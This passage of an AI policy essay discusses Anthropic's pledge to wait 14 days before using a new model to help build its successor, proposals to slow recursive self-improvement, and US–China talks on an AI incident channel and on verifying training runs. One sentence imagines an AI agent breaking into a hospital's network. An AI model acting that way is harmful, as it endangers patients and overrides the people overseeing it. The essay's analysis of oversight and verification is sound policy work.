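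Records of chip-hours cannot show whether a developer keeps certain other promises. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A cloud provider cannot see which model helped write an experiment's code, but an embedded evaluator might, since Amodei proposes giving such evaluators the same access as employees.

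Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI might need six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Reliable monitoring could confirm that a company had kept its promise to wait, but it would not make the promise more useful.

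OpenAI's leaders also wrote about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, interprets them as wanting Anthropic to share its figures too. This would reveal capability much more directly than a count of chips. The race models give a reason for caution, because companies with similar capabilities would learn exactly how close they were. Shared figures could still support a law that slows every company at a given level of capability, since a company would then gain less from knowing that it was nearly in front.

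Several prominent Chinese experts rejected the idea of slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued that China should not restrict its industry unnecessarily. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports exist alongside innovation. On this view, reports would make AI safer without slowing its development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, which reports the discussion, adds that the experts favored working with the United States on safety.

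### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss sharing some information. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions reports on training runs or computing capacity.

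*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. His aim is close to the hope that visibility can calm a race, but the agreed channel is for accidents. An alert that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's network would not show how many chips either side was using to train its next model.

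Progress since then has been slow. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

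The balance between the two countries may explain some of this caution. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the limited results of the September summit may be nearly the most that current relations allow, though he thinks the talks could still build some confidence. In terms of the race models, the gap between the countries is not large enough to be safe, and they are not certain that they are level. Exact figures on computing capacity could lead either country to speed up.

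Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in the same article that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. The same order would apply to training runs, because a government that does not collect reports on large runs at home has no reliable information to give another government.

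If the channel ever included training runs, it could begin with a notice that a run above an agreed size was about to start. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles. The notice gave the date and the areas of launch and impact, but nothing about the missile's design. Each side could also detect the launch with its own satellites and radar. A training run has no such outward sign, so until the two countries accepted meters or inspectors in each other's data centers, the receiving government would have to take the notice largely on trust.
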